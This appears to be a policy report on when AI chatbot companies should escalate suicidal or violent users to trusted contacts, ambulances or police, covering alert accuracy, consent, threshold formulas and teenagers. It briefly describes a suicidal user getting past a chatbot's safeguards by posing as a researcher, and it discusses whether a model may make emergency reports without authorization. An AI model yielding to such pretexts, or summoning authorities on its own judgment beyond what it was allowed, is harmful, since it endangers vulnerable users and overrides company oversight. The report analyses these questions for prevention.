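In September the researchers sent psychologists any conversation that the judge had flagged at least once in four readings and the classifier had missed. This produced more false alarms than the psychologists could keep reviewing, so for the December conversations the researchers required three flags out of four. The stricter rule doesn't seem to have missed much, because none of the 318 September conversations with only one or two flags turned out to be a real case in which the user got no crisis resources.

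Clinicians agree less when the question requires more judgment. OpenAI asked psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors whether ChatGPT's responses to people in distress were desirable, and they agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time. Two people answering yes or no at random would agree half the time. The clinicians rated ChatGPT's responses rather than the users' danger, so the result doesn't show how well OpenAI's reviewers judge whether to send an alert. The company has not said how often those reviewers are right.

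There is better evidence on how well clinicians predict self-harm. *Accuracy of Clinician Predictions of Future Self-Harm* (Woodford et al., 2019) combined eight studies covering 22,499 patients who had been in a hospital for self-harm or psychiatric care. Clinicians using their own judgment identified only 31% of the patients who later harmed themselves and correctly rated 85% of the others as low risk. These clinicians could assess their patients in person, while a company reviewer has only a transcript. However, the clinicians were predicting over a longer period, which is a different task from judging the next few hours.

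If reviewers were this accurate with the 10,790 alerts in the example, they would approve 248 of the 800 correct alerts and about 1,500 of the 9,990 false ones. The share of correct alerts would rise from 7.4% to about 14%, but the reviewers would dismiss the alerts for 552 people who were about to attempt suicide.

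## Deciding when outside help may be summoned

Many alerts will be wrong, so a company has to decide how likely an emergency must be before it sends anyone to a user's home. Clinicians, campaigners, bereaved families and ethicists disagree about this. Some would never send help without consent, and others would leave more of the decision to companies or their software. Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no major chatbot company that reported suicidal users to police or connected them directly to a human helper when they wrote *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026), a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI.

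### Never without consent

Trans Lifeline holds this view most firmly. For its 2024 report, researchers collected 210 survey responses and interviewed 26 people who had lived through mental health crises. Trans Lifeline wants crisis lines to stop assessing suicide risk, stop working with police, and end involuntary dispatch. It also rejects consent given under pressure, such as when a caller accepts an ambulance after a counselor tells her that police will come otherwise.

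Some disability-rights bodies agree. In 2015 the United Nations Committee on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities called for an absolute ban on detaining people because of an impairment, even if they seem dangerous to themselves. Civil-liberties groups have written more about police demands for data. EFF, an American digital-rights group, argues that police should need a warrant to read chat logs. A company that volunteers those logs lets police read them without a warrant, although emergencies have long been an exception to the warrant rule.

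The main argument for requiring consent is that people in danger won't speak honestly if doing so could bring the police. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 202 American adults with recent mental health problems who had used a chatbot for emotional support. Participants ranked six possible replies to a user who is thinking about suicide, and their rankings were used to score how strongly they preferred crisis resources or a human helper to more conversation with the chatbot. The average score was +1.30 among people with no suicidal thoughts in the past year, +0.54 among those who had had them, and +0.07, or almost no preference, among those with two or more signs of high risk. Connecting the user to a human immediately was the first choice of 21.8% and the last choice of 24.8%. The survey was small and didn't ask about police visits, though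 people would probably like those less than helplines or human helpers.

Sophie Rottenberg's death is a hard case for a strict consent rule, which would have forbidden ChatGPT to report her plan to kill herself. She had instructed it not to refer her to professionals and to keep everything private, according to WKBW's *Families and lawmakers grapple with how to ensure no one else's final*. Around early November 2024, she told it that she planned to kill herself after Thanksgiving. In The New York Times' *What My Daughter Told ChatGPT Before She Took Her Life* (2025), her mother, Laura Reiley, asked whether the chatbot should have been programmed to report the danger to someone who could have intervened.

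But Reiley also suspects that Sophie hid her darkest thoughts from her human therapist because she feared being committed to a hospital. If so, the therapist had already lost the chance to help because therapists have the power to intervene. Sophie did tell her parents in December that she was suicidal, though she described the crisis as temporary, and she died about two months later. An alert in November might have reached them a month sooner, but nobody can know whether that would have saved her.

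### Only once an attempt has begun

This position seems to have no organized advocates, though Samaritans' practice of respecting most adults' refusals comes fairly close. An overdose may need medical treatment that no conversation can replace. A company following this position wouldn't have to predict what anyone will do and could explain the rule to users in one sentence. People who only have suicidal thoughts could keep talking without fearing a visit.

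One reason to override a refusal at this point is that a person who refuses an ambulance may well be glad a month later that it came. Most people who survive a suicide attempt do not go on to kill themselves. A 2002 review by Owens, Horrocks and House found that between 0.5% and 2% of patients treated after self-harm died by suicide within a year, though the share rose with time.

A company that summoned help only after an attempt had begun would help least with guns, the most lethal method. Conner, Azrael and Miller estimated in 2019 that about 90% of American suicide attempts with a gun were fatal, compared with about 2% of drug overdoses. An overdose often leaves hours for treatment, while a gunshot usually leaves none. The counterargument is that sending police to someone with a gun is also the most dangerous kind of dispatch, so acting earlier might not save more people.

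### When trained reviewers judge the risk to be imminent

The 988 network's policy is the best-developed version of this approach. Some people who have lost relatives support it, as do some clinicians. Reiley points out that human therapists work under rules that limit confidentiality when a patient may die. Holly Wilcox, the suicide prevention researcher at Johns Hopkins, told NPR that she would like a trained person to "jump into the conversation" and ask the user what is going on. A discussion between the psychiatrist Allen Frances and the psychologist Ursula Whiteside in Psychiatric Times (2025) includes a proposal that AI companies help fund crisis services so that people are available to take direct handoffs. OpenAI's promise to contact the authorities about some suicidal teenagers also fits this approach.

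People can consider context that a score leaves out, but they still can't reliably predict suicide. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, who co-founded the first American suicide prevention center, as saying that only three or four of every hundred people at high risk will die by suicide over the next couple of years. They also describe a debate among clinicians about whether to assign risk levels at all. A person rated low-risk may soon act on thoughts they didn't mention, and one rated high-risk may be hospitalized after the danger has passed.

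A therapist can explain the limits of confidentiality at the first appointment, but a company reviewer never meets the user. Some users object to anyone reading their conversations. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports a proposed class action by two ChatGPT users who say OpenAI misled them about how private their conversations were.

The proposals from Wilcox and Psychiatric Times avoid much of this problem. The reviewer would mainly bring a counselor into the chat, and the counselor would decide whether anyone needed to go to the user in person. In 39% of imminent-risk calls in the 2012 study of 988's predecessor, counselors judged that nobody needed to go because the danger had fallen enough by the end of the call.

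### Whenever software passes a set score

Hardly anyone argues for sending police because of a score alone, but scores commonly trigger milder steps. Chatbots show helplines automatically, and some state laws require this. Adam Raine's parents rely on a version of the same idea when they complain that nobody stepped in after OpenAI's software flagged his messages.

A fixed score works at any hour, treats identical messages the same way and doesn't require a stranger to read them. But its meaning can change when the company updates its software or a different group of people starts using the product. The legal scholar Mason Marks warned in 2019 that automated suicide detection on social media could cause confrontations with police and unnecessary hospital stays. A score is good enough for deciding whose conversation a person should look at, because a mistake at that stage does much less harm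 than summoning help by mistake.

### A formula for the threshold

A simple calculation can show what these positions disagree about. It has three parts:

- *p* is the chance of a true emergency, meaning that the user has begun a life-threatening attempt or will do so within hours.
- *b* is how much a response lowers the chance of death in a true emergency.
- *c* is the average harm of a dispatch, whether or not the emergency is real. It uses the same units, so a *c* of 1 in 1,000 means that each dispatch does as much harm as a 1 in 1,000 chance of death.

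Sending help does more good than harm if *p* × *b* is greater than *c*. Dividing both sides by *b* gives the threshold:

*p* > *c* ÷ *b*

Suppose a response lowers the chance of death by 10 percentage points. The threshold is then 1% (0.001 ÷ 0.10) if *c* is 1 in 1,000, and 10% if *c* is 1 in 100. In the previous section's example, 7.4% of the software's alerts were correct, which would justify a dispatch under the 1% threshold but not the 10% threshold.

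Both values are plausible. The Allegheny County study found roughly one extra death for every 100 involuntary holds on which doctors might have disagreed. The holds alone would make *c* about 1 in 1,000 if one dispatch in ten led to such a hold, and about 1 in 100 if every dispatch did. Killings by police would add only around 1 in 100,000. Injuries, handcuffing, hospital bills and lost jobs would add more, but there is no agreed way to convert these harms into a chance of death.

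The benefit of a dispatch is even less certain, because nobody has compared similar people in similar danger with and without one. It can't exceed the chance that the person would otherwise die. A benefit of 10 percentage points is therefore possible when the method is a gun but may be too high for a typical overdose.

People who favor a strict consent rule tend to think that the harm of intervening (*c*) is large and the benefit (*b*) is small. 988's policy makes more sense if the benefit is large when risk is imminent. Some supporters of consent would reject the calculation, because they think an adult has a right to refuse help even when accepting it would probably save their life.

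### Comparing each step with a gentler one

The company should compare a police visit with the next gentlest step, rather than with doing nothing. Suppose a counselor in the chat would lower the chance of death by 7 percentage points and a police visit would lower it by 10, so the extra benefit of the visit is only 3 points. If the visit also adds harm of 1 in 1,000, the threshold for police is 3.3% instead of 1%. If it adds harm of 1 in 100, the threshold is 33%.

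If the user won't talk to the counselor, that option is gone and the threshold for dispatch falls back toward its earlier level. A refusal can therefore make a dispatch easier to justify even though the company has learned nothing new about the danger. This applies only if the company offered a person who was ready to talk, not just a phone number at the bottom of a long message.

### Adding the cost of silence

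If an alert policy makes some users stop mentioning suicide, the formula should include that harm too. The amount to add to *c* is the number of people who stop mentioning it per dispatch, multiplied by the increase in each person's chance of death.

For example, suppose a million users disclose suicidal thoughts in a week and the company sends help to 1,000 of them. If 1% of the million stop confiding once they learn about the policy, that is ten people per dispatch. If no longer confiding raises each person's chance of death by 1 in 10,000, this adds 1 in 1,000 to the harm of every dispatch. With a benefit of 10 percentage points and an original *c* of 1 in 1,000, the threshold rises from 1% to 2%. If 10% stop confiding, the threshold rises to 11%.

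These numbers are invented, and the real ones are unknown. In Varadarajan and colleagues' survey, 21.3% of people said they had turned to AI partly because they feared what might happen if they told a professional. One participant was caring for a husband with Alzheimer's disease and had nobody to watch him during a hospital stay. But only 5.9% gave distrust or fear of the system as their most important reason. Far more worried about burdening someone, and a promise never to call the police wouldn't remove that worry. Some users might confide in an AI because they hope somebody will come.

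In *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, Christakis (2026) argues that uncertainty about confidentiality is enough to make users censor themselves. If he is right, companies could reduce this self-censorship by saying exactly when they will alert someone. But in *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?*, Cheon, Joo and colleagues (2026) examined 27 public documents from six major American AI companies and found that none of the companies disclosed which specific facts would lead it to report a user to the authorities, or whether it would tell the user afterward.

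### Five test cases

The values in this table are assumptions, chosen to show how the same rule can lead to different decisions.

| Case | Chance of a true emergency | Benefit of a dispatch | Harm of a dispatch | Threshold | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pills swallowed, ambulance refused | 50% | 2 points | 1 in 1,000 | 5% | Send an ambulance |
| Gun at hand, no stated time | 1% | 10 points | 1 in 100 | 10% | Bring in a counselor |
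| Long-standing thoughts, no plan | 0.01% | 10 points | 1 in 1,000 | 1% | Keep talking and offer support |
| Novelist's suicide scene | Under 0.01% | 10 points | 1 in 1,000 | 1% | Ask, then help with the scene |
| Report about a friend | 20% | 0.1 points | 1 in 1,000 | 100% | Help the user call |

Suppose the user who writes at two in the morning says that he has swallowed a bottle of pills and doesn't want an ambulance. Even if only half of such messages are true, the chance that his is true is ten times the threshold. Delay could be deadly, because someone who has taken too much acetaminophen (Tylenol) may feel well for a day while it damages their liver, and the antidote works best within about eight hours. But if the company's call brought police and always ended in a harmful hold, *c* could be 1 in 100. The threshold would then be 50%, and the dispatch would do no more good than harm.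 The company should therefore ask for an ambulance and say that it knows of no weapon, if that is true.

If the same user has a gun beside him but hasn't said when he means to act, a counselor should ask about timing and whether someone could lock the gun away. Asking would be faster than sending police, whose arrival could turn a suicidal crisis into a shooting. If he then writes that he will do it tonight and stops replying, the chance might rise to 20%. But he might act before anyone arrived, so the benefit might be only 5 points. With *c* at 1 in 100, the threshold would also be 20%. Careful people could disagree about that case, and the available evidence wouldn't settle it.

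A safety plan and regular treatment would suit someone who has thought about suicide for years, but has no plan to act on those thoughts, much better than a police visit. Litman's estimate of three or four deaths per hundred people over two years works out to about 1 in 21,000 on any one day. Even if a visit prevented every death that day, a 1 in 1,000 risk of harm from the visit would be about twenty times as large as the benefit. Police would also probably be sent repeatedly, because the thoughts would recur.

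A novelist writing a suicide scene is almost certainly safe, but a suicidal user can also claim to be writing fiction or doing research. Saltz and Leibowicz describe an essay by the writer Django Ellenhorn, who was suicidal when he got past a chatbot's safeguards by claiming to be a student doing research. The chatbot can ask whether any of the scene reflects how the user feels, which a real novelist can answer in a few seconds. A company should require evidence from outside the story, such as an earlier message about the user's own plans, before it involves anyone else.

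The last user says that a friend has just texted her about taking an overdose. The emergency may well be real, but this user can call 911 herself. Unlike the company, she knows the friend's name and perhaps the address, so a separate report from the company would add almost nothing. The chatbot should help her make the call and tell her what the dispatcher will ask. The answer would change if the user were a child alone with an unconscious parent and couldn't phone. The chatbot should also ask gently whether the "friend" is the user, since some people find it easier to describe their own danger as someone else's.

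### Why threats to others are different

A mistaken visit to a suicidal user harms the person it was meant to protect. When a user threatens someone else, the possible victim would be protected by a visit without bearing its harms, and hasn't agreed to take the risk of going unprotected. Respect for the user's choices is therefore a reason to hesitate before sending help to a suicidal person, but a poor reason to let him endanger someone else.

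*第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu, describes the Florida case of Darren Zhou, a 25-year-old financial analyst who kept contacting his former girlfriend from temporary phone numbers after she tried to block him. He told ChatGPT that he would wait for her outside her gym with flowers and, if she refused to take him back, shoot her and then himself. OpenAI reported him to the FBI. Detectives compared the chat logs with texts he had sent her, and he later pleaded guilty and received eight years of probation. *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026) reports that, according to his lawyer, he had owned no guns.

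Zhou's plan included his own suicide, so a company that never reported suicide cases to the police would have had to ignore the threat to his former girlfriend. It makes more sense to apply the rules for violence to any credible threat to another person, even if the user is also suicidal.

The harm of a mistaken report still has to be weighed. In September 2026, police in Florida arrested a woman who had told Claude that she would attack a sheriff's office with a gun, after Anthropic detected the messages and contacted the authorities. Cheon and colleagues use her case to show how a conversation that a company reports to prevent harm can later be used by a court to decide on punishment. They argue that each use needs its own justification. They would require a serious harm, a judgment based on facts or good faith, and normally an identifiable target. For suicide reports, police and prosecutors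 also shouldn't use what the person told a chatbot as evidence against them. A company can't impose that limit by itself, so lawmakers would have to.

### Which evidence each step needs

A message to a trusted contact does less harm than a police visit but isn't harmless. The 988 Lifeline warns that relatives' reactions to a police visit can endanger some people, including LGBTQ+ youth who haven't come out to their parents and people with violent partners. An alert from a chatbot could do the same if it reached the wrong relative. *I had nobody to turn to* (2026), a study of LGBTQ+ people's chatbot use, found that some users relied on chatbots for privacy because they were not yet open about their identity. These users also have the most to lose if someone else learns what they wrote.

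If a message to a contact the user chose lowers the chance of death by 2 percentage points and does harm equivalent to a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, the threshold is 0.5%. The other percentages in this table come from the earlier examples, and a company should replace all of them once it has real data.

| Step | Evidence required | Rough threshold | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about suicide and show a helpline | Any sign of suicidal thoughts | None | The model |
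| Warm transfer to a counselor | Suicidal thoughts and the user's agreement | None | The user |
| Review by company staff | A plan, intent to act, or an attempt | Well under 0.5% | Software |
| Message to a trusted contact | A serious concern and a contact named in advance | 0.5% | A trained reviewer |
| Voluntary dispatch | A need for help in person and the user's agreement | None | The user, with a counselor's advice |
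| Ambulance without consent | A credible statement that an attempt has begun | 5% | A counselor, or a reviewer if the user stops replying |
| Police without consent | Intent to act very soon, the means at hand, and no gentler step that works | 10% to 33% | A counselor and a supervisor |
| Police referral for violence | A credible and imminent threat to someone else | Set separately | Senior reviewers with expert advice |

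This combines two of the four positions. An ambulance can go without consent once an attempt has begun. Before that, a trained person must judge the risk to be imminent and must try to talk with the user, unless the user has stopped replying. Software can filter which cases people see, but it can't send anyone. For a teenager, a linked parent would usually replace the trusted contact, unless the conversation suggests the parent is part of the danger.

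The police row also needs an exception for when an ambulance crew can't get through a locked door, because police or firefighters may have to open it. In some places police also go to every overdose, whatever the caller asks for, so a company that calls for an ambulance there should use the higher estimate of harm.

### Whether a model may act without a human decision

The best argument for letting a model call an ambulance by itself is speed. Some overdoses can kill within the hour that OpenAI allows for a Trusted Contact review. The formula also seems to support an automatic call in this case. If half of the users who announce an overdose are telling the truth, the chance is far above the 5% threshold. Even if only one in five is, the chance is still four times the threshold.

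But that chance could fall once the public learned about the rule. If a certain kind of message reliably brought an ambulance, more people would send fake ones, as a prank or to harass someone. If 49 of every 50 such messages were fake, the chance of a true emergency would be 2%, which is below the threshold. Fake messages could also fool a human reviewer, but the reviewer could notice that 30 similar messages had arrived in ten minutes and suspect a prank.

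A model can also repeat a mistake many more times than one careless reviewer could before someone noticed. If a faulty update made ChatGPT wrongly call an ambulance for one in 100,000 of its 900 million weekly users, it would send 9,000 unnecessary ambulances in a week. Those ambulances would be unavailable to people having heart attacks.

Some machines already call emergency services automatically. New car models in the European Union must have a system that dials 112 after a serious crash, and recent iPhones can call for help if they detect one. After Apple introduced that feature in 2022, dispatchers near American ski resorts reported many false calls from skiers' phones. An iPhone gives its owner a chance to cancel the call, which prevents some mistakes. The same safeguard would work less well for a chatbot, because a suicidal user might cancel a correct call.

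Cheon and colleagues would require a person to review every case before a company reports it to the authorities, partly because automated systems are the first to read these conversations. Anthropic bars Claude from making unauthorized reports because Claude's judgment is limited, a reason that could weaken as models improve. The risks of pranks and of one error repeated thousands of times would remain even if a model judged individual conversations as well as a clinician.

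A company can get most of the benefit of a fast response without letting a model decide whether to summon help. It can move messages that announce a suicide attempt to the front of the review queue and keep someone on duty at all hours who can answer within a minute or two. While that person reads, the model can ask what the user took and where they are. The model can also place a call if the user asks for one, since the decision is then the user's.

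The harder case is when a user announces an overdose and no reviewer answers. An automatic call for an ambulance might save someone who would otherwise die waiting. A company could reasonably let adults turn this feature on in advance, much as people accept crash detection by keeping it switched on. Before making it the default, the company would need to show that most such alerts were correct even after users knew about the feature, and agree with emergency services on an hourly limit for the system's calls. It should never extend the exception to police, because a mistaken police visit does more harm and the evidence for one is usually a prediction.

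## Asking for consent, before and during a crisis

A company needs much less evidence of danger to send help that a user wants, so it has good reason to ask first. But people tick consent boxes without knowing what they are agreeing to, and someone who wants to die may refuse help that they would have accepted a week earlier.

### Three kinds of consent

A user gives advance consent by agreeing, while well, to something that may happen in a later crisis. A user gives consent in the moment by agreeing, during the crisis, to a step the chatbot has just proposed. Any other action is taken without consent, even if the company warned the user about it.

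| | Advance consent | Consent in the moment | No consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | A user names his sister in March, and she gets a message in June | A user lets a counselor join the chat | A counselor sends an ambulance that the user has refused |
| Main weakness | The user may have forgotten or changed his mind | The crisis may have impaired his judgment | He may never confide in anyone again |

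A user's agreement means little unless they know who may be told, what that person will learn and what could happen next. Companies can easily leave out what could happen next. Someone who agrees to talk to a counselor has not agreed to a police visit, although the counselor may be able to request one.

Consent to alert one person or service doesn't cover alerting another. *Relic and Gumi* (2026) describes a pilot of an AI companion in which each participant named an emergency contact. Signs of an emergency would have triggered a message to that contact and the researcher, but no such signs appeared. The pilot's designers ruled out automated contact with emergency services unless a project justified it, had it reviewed and obtained consent for it separately.

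### Psychiatric advance directives

Psychiatry has long experience with advance consent. In a psychiatric advance directive, a person sets out while well how they want to be treated in a mental health crisis. Mental Health America's *Psychiatric Advance Directive* suggests listing preferred medications and hospitals, people to notify, and someone to look after children or pets. The person can also appoint an agent to make decisions for them. In the US, a directive takes effect when a health care provider finds that the person lacks the capacity to make informed decisions about their own care, according to the American Psychiatric Association's *Psychiatric Advance Directives*. Doctors can still override a directive in an emergency.

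Tinland, Loubière and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of Psychiatric Advance Directives Facilitated by Peer Workers on Compulsory Admission*, tested directives in a randomized trial in France. The 394 participants had schizophrenia, bipolar I disorder or schizoaffective disorder, and all had been hospitalized involuntarily within the past year. Half received a blank directive and an offer of help from a peer worker. The other half only heard about directives and could write one if they wished.

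Over the next year, 27.0% of the first group had an involuntary admission, compared with 39.9% of the second. The difference in admissions of any kind was much smaller (35.7% against 39.9%) and could have been due to chance. The main change was therefore that a larger share of the people admitted to a hospital had agreed to go.

The directives alone may not explain the whole difference in involuntary admissions. At the second group's rate, about 25 more people in the first group would have been admitted involuntarily. But only 29 people in the first group used their directive in a crisis, and clinicians followed it in 22 cases, so almost every directive used would have had to prevent an involuntary admission to account for the difference. Talking with a peer worker probably helped too.

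*Advance directives in patients with schizophrenia* cites two meta-analyses of trials that also found a benefit, with advance statements reducing involuntary commitments by 25% and 23%. The participants in these trials had severe mental illness, so the benefit could be different for a typical chatbot user.

Many directives fail because nobody can find them or clinicians ignore them. *Integration of Psychiatric Advance Directives Into the Patient-Accessible Electronic Health Record* (Schwarz, Meier-Diedrich and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of 41 studies of patients' views, 25 of which reported that professionals did not follow directives. Patients at a London mental health trust also doubted whether anyone would find or honor theirs, according to *Implementing Advance Choice Documents as Part of Routine Mental Health Care* (Namasaba, Mohan and colleagues, 2026). A chatbot company could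 easily find a user's instructions, because it would hold them in the account where the crisis appeared.

### How Trusted Contact compares

OpenAI's Trusted Contact feature meets part of this standard. The user chooses the recipient, who has to accept, and OpenAI publishes a sample of the message the recipient would get. A user who reads the sample knows who may be contacted and what that person will be told.

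Users who agree to a phone call from a trusted contact may not realize that the contact could also send the police. OpenAI's *Adding and managing a trusted contact* advises users to talk with the person first and suggests ways to begin, such as saying that a phone call would feel best. None of the suggestions covers whether the contact should call the police, although the alert includes an instruction for worried contacts to call emergency services.

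OpenAI could fix this by letting users write instructions that go out with the alert. One user might write: "Call me first. If I don't answer, call Sam next door, who has a key. Ask for a mobile crisis team, and send an ambulance if I've taken something." The sister could still call the police if she thought he would otherwise die, but she would know what he wanted.

Setting up the feature takes little more than a name, an email address and a ticked consent box, but the user has to know that it exists and expect to need it. In the French trial, 54.6% of people who were offered a peer worker's help completed a directive, compared with 7.1% of those who were only told about directives. If 7% of the estimated 1.35 million users a week who show signs of suicidal planning or intent had a trusted contact, more than 1.25 million would still be without one. The real share could be higher, because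 naming a friend is much easier than writing a directive, or lower, because everyone in the trial had recently been hospitalized involuntarily and had an obvious reason to plan.

Some users have nobody to name as a Trusted Contact. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, 40.1% of participants said they turned to AI partly because they had no one they trusted to talk to, and 62.4% did not want to burden or worry another person. AI was the only support for 16.3%, and most of that group had had suicidal thoughts in the past year. Trusted Contact is therefore least likely to cover some of the people who most need it. During a calm conversation, ChatGPT could offer to help set it up, and OpenAI could let users choose a call from a peer worker instead of an alert to a friend.

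A contact can also be the source of the danger. A controlling partner might pressure a user to name him as her contact and then use an alert against her in a custody dispute. If she removes him, OpenAI notifies him, which could put her at risk. She should be able to switch off alerts to him without his knowing.

### Whether a user in crisis can withdraw

OpenAI says users can remove their contact at any time. Its published instructions don't cover what happens if a user does this after ChatGPT warns of a possible alert but before a reviewer decides whether to send it.

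In a psychiatric self-binding directive, or Ulysses contract, a person agrees in advance to involuntary treatment and cannot revoke that agreement during the kind of crisis it covers, as *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* explains. Dutch law has provided for these directives since 2008, according to van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues (2023) in *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*.

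*Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) analyzed comments from 565 people with bipolar disorder in a British survey. Of these, 82% supported self-binding directives, mostly because they thought illness distorted their decisions. One wrote that "it is my well views and opinions that should be acted upon". Twelve percent rejected them, and 40% of this group said their thinking when unwell was still valid. Only about 6% of the people invited completed the survey, so the true level of support could be quite different.

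Someone who has had several manic episodes may know what illness does to their judgment, but a ChatGPT user in a first suicidal crisis does not. A self-binding directive also needs a signature from someone on the treatment team, while Trusted Contact only requires the user to tick a box. Withdrawing consent should therefore take effect immediately unless the user chose a delay, perhaps 24 hours, when setting up the feature. If someone withdraws right after a warning, the chatbot should ask why, since the contact may be dangerous, or the user may be about to act and not want to be stopped.

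### How to ask during a crisis

Suppose the user at two in the morning has pills within reach. The chatbot should start with the question he hasn't answered: "Are you thinking of taking them tonight?" If he writes that he doesn't know, it could continue:

"You don't have to get through tonight alone. I can bring a counselor into this chat, help you text your sister, or stay here while you put the pills somewhere hard to reach. The counselor would see our last few messages and try to work out a plan with you. If they thought you were about to die, they could send an ambulance or police even if you said no. Which of these would be easiest?"

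The request offers choices, including one that involves nobody else, and mentions the police before he agrees to anything. If he says he doesn't want anyone coming to his home, the chatbot should ask what worries him. If he fears the police, he might prefer to text his sister. If he fears that she will panic, the chatbot can help him write a message asking her to come over and just sit with him.

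When people with suicidal thoughts refuse outside help, chatbots almost never ask what is stopping them from getting it. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) tested 17 chatbots in September 2026. A simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts and then refused outside help up to ten times. The chatbots recommended help in all 2,550 conversations, but only 2.0% of the 8,818 replies that urged help after a refusal asked what stood in the way.

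Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped recommending outside help after the first refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash nearly always continued through all ten refusals. The chatbots that stopped soonest were more likely to present themselves as the user's support. The researchers tested the models without the instructions and safeguards that a finished app may have, and the simulated user never gave reasons for refusing, as a real person might. Still, repeating an offer that someone has refused is unlikely to persuade them, and dropping the subject could leave them with only the chatbot for support.

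The kind of help a chatbot suggests may also matter. In Varadarajan and colleagues' survey, people whose chatbots had suggested a friend, relative or peer were more likely to report contacting someone they trusted. Suggestions of professional or crisis support had no detectable link with contacting a professional. This is a good reason to test suggesting a friend, relative or peer alongside the usual helpline number, though it doesn't prove that such suggestions worked, because chatbots may suggest friends more often to people who have mentioned having some.

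### Whether a suicidal person can decide

988 justifies overriding refusals partly by arguing that a suicidal crisis impairs judgment. If it always did, asking for consent would have little point, because a person's agreement would be no more reliable than their refusal.

Clinicians assess capacity by checking whether a patient can understand the relevant information, appreciate that it applies to them, reason about the options and express a choice. Olié, Catanzaro and colleagues (2023), in *The capacity to consent to treatment is altered in suicidal patients*, tested these abilities in 60 patients with depression at two French hospitals. Of these patients, 60% scored too low on understanding, 53% on reasoning and 30% on appreciation.

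The 33 patients who had ever attempted suicide scored lower than the 27 who hadn't. The median patient with a past attempt passed on appreciation but not on understanding or reasoning, while the median patient without one passed all three. Some of those attempts may have been years earlier, so the study doesn't show how people think during a suicidal crisis. Hospital patients are also likely to be more ill than most chatbot users. The results suggest that depression often impairs capacity, but that many depressed patients retain it.

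A calm, articulate refusal does not settle the question either. Aliyev, Vokoun and Lukas (2025), in *A pragmatic and ethical guide for addressing life‐sustaining treatments*, warn that suicidal patients who are alert and oriented may still have significantly impaired capacity. Someone therefore has to ask questions to assess the person's capacity.

Capacity also depends on the decision. A person may be able to decide whether his sister should get a text but unable to weigh the risks of refusing an antidote. Under the Mental Capacity Act in England and Wales, adults are presumed to have capacity unless someone shows otherwise, and making an unwise decision does not prove that they lack it.

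Suppose the user has swallowed a large amount of acetaminophen and refuses an ambulance because he feels fine. A counselor could explain that his liver may already be at risk, then ask him to describe in his own words what might happen if he waited until morning. If he says he will sleep it off, he either hasn't understood the danger or doesn't believe it applies to him. If he describes the danger accurately and says he wants to die, it is less clear whether he is able to make this decision. He may have all four abilities, or depression may be making a treatable problem seem hopeless. The counselor would then have to decide, without being sure, whether to override his refusal.

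An assessment of capacity has one advantage over a prediction, because it concerns what the person can do now. In *Suicide risk assessment*, Teismann, Janssen and Heering (2026) recommend basing care on a patient's needs, current suicidal thoughts and behavior, and decision-making capacity rather than on predictions. They modeled an assessment of suicide risk in patients who had just left a psychiatric hospital. For every suicide it correctly predicted on a given day, it wrongly flagged about 4,600 people.

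The model could ask some of the questions in a capacity assessment, but a trained counselor should judge the answers. If the user stops replying, nobody can assess his capacity. He may have passed out or closed the window.

### Telling users about alerts

Many people confide in chatbots because they expect few consequences. The 21 users interviewed for *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* (2025) saw chatbots as a lower-stakes alternative to therapy. In *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026), almost all participants said they shared more when a chatbot seemed empathic, and most did nothing to protect their privacy. A clause in a privacy policy that users accepted a year earlier does not give them meaningful notice that a chatbot may trigger emergency intervention.

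The chatbot should therefore explain the rule when suicide first comes up. If the company follows the thresholds in the previous section, the chatbot might write: "You can talk to me about wanting to die. Talking about it won't by itself bring anyone to your door. If you tell me you've started an attempt, or that you're about to, a person may read this and send help." It should never promise confidentiality that the company won't keep. Users seem to want this honesty. When Varadarajan and colleagues asked people to rate seven qualities of a chatbot's replies, openness about the limits of privacy came second and warmth came last.

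Some users will say less after reading such a notice, and a few will learn what to leave out. But a secret policy would become public after the first unexpected police visit, and people might then assume it was much broader than it is. A clear rule could reassure the much larger group of people who have suicidal thoughts but aren't about to act.

The notice also has to be accurate for the people in most danger. OpenAI tells users that crisis lines may make exceptions to confidentiality in rare cases of "immediate, clear danger", and that the listener will first try to work with them. Involuntary dispatch is rare among 988 callers overall, but not among those at imminent risk.

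Telling a user just before an alert goes out is riskier, because he might leave or attempt suicide sooner. There seems to be no good estimate of how often this happens. OpenAI accepts this risk in Trusted Contact, which always warns the user first. That seems reasonable, since few people would flee because a friend they chose was about to get a message.

If an ambulance is coming, a warning lets the user unlock the door and tell the crew what he took. If police are coming and he has a gun, it is dangerous either to warn him or not to. An unexpected knock could frighten him into picking up the gun, but he might shoot himself if he knew they were on the way. The company should normally tell him. A counselor could delay the warning if the user has said he will try to kill himself if anyone comes, and should record the reason.

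After sending an alert, the company should tell the user who received it, what it contained and how to complain. Canadian law already requires a written notice. OpenAI's published steps for Trusted Contact include a warning to the user that OpenAI may message the contact, but no notice after it has done so.

### Teenagers

A parental alert is not based on the teenager's consent, even if the teenager agreed to link the accounts. A 14-year-old may have accepted the link because it was the only way to keep the phone. The justification for the alert is that parents are responsible for their children's safety.

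The law lets many teenagers seek some kinds of care without a parent's permission. Young people can generally consent to outpatient mental health treatment from age 12 in California if they are mature enough, from 13 in Washington State and from 14 in Pennsylvania. In England, 16-year-olds can usually consent to treatment, and younger children can if they understand enough about it. These rules don't prevent a therapist from telling parents when a child's life is in danger.

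California's rule for therapists would be a useful model for chatbot companies. A therapist who treats a minor without a parent's consent must still involve the parents unless the therapist decides, after talking with the minor, that involving them would be inappropriate. A company could likewise alert parents by default but have someone check for reasons not to send each alert.

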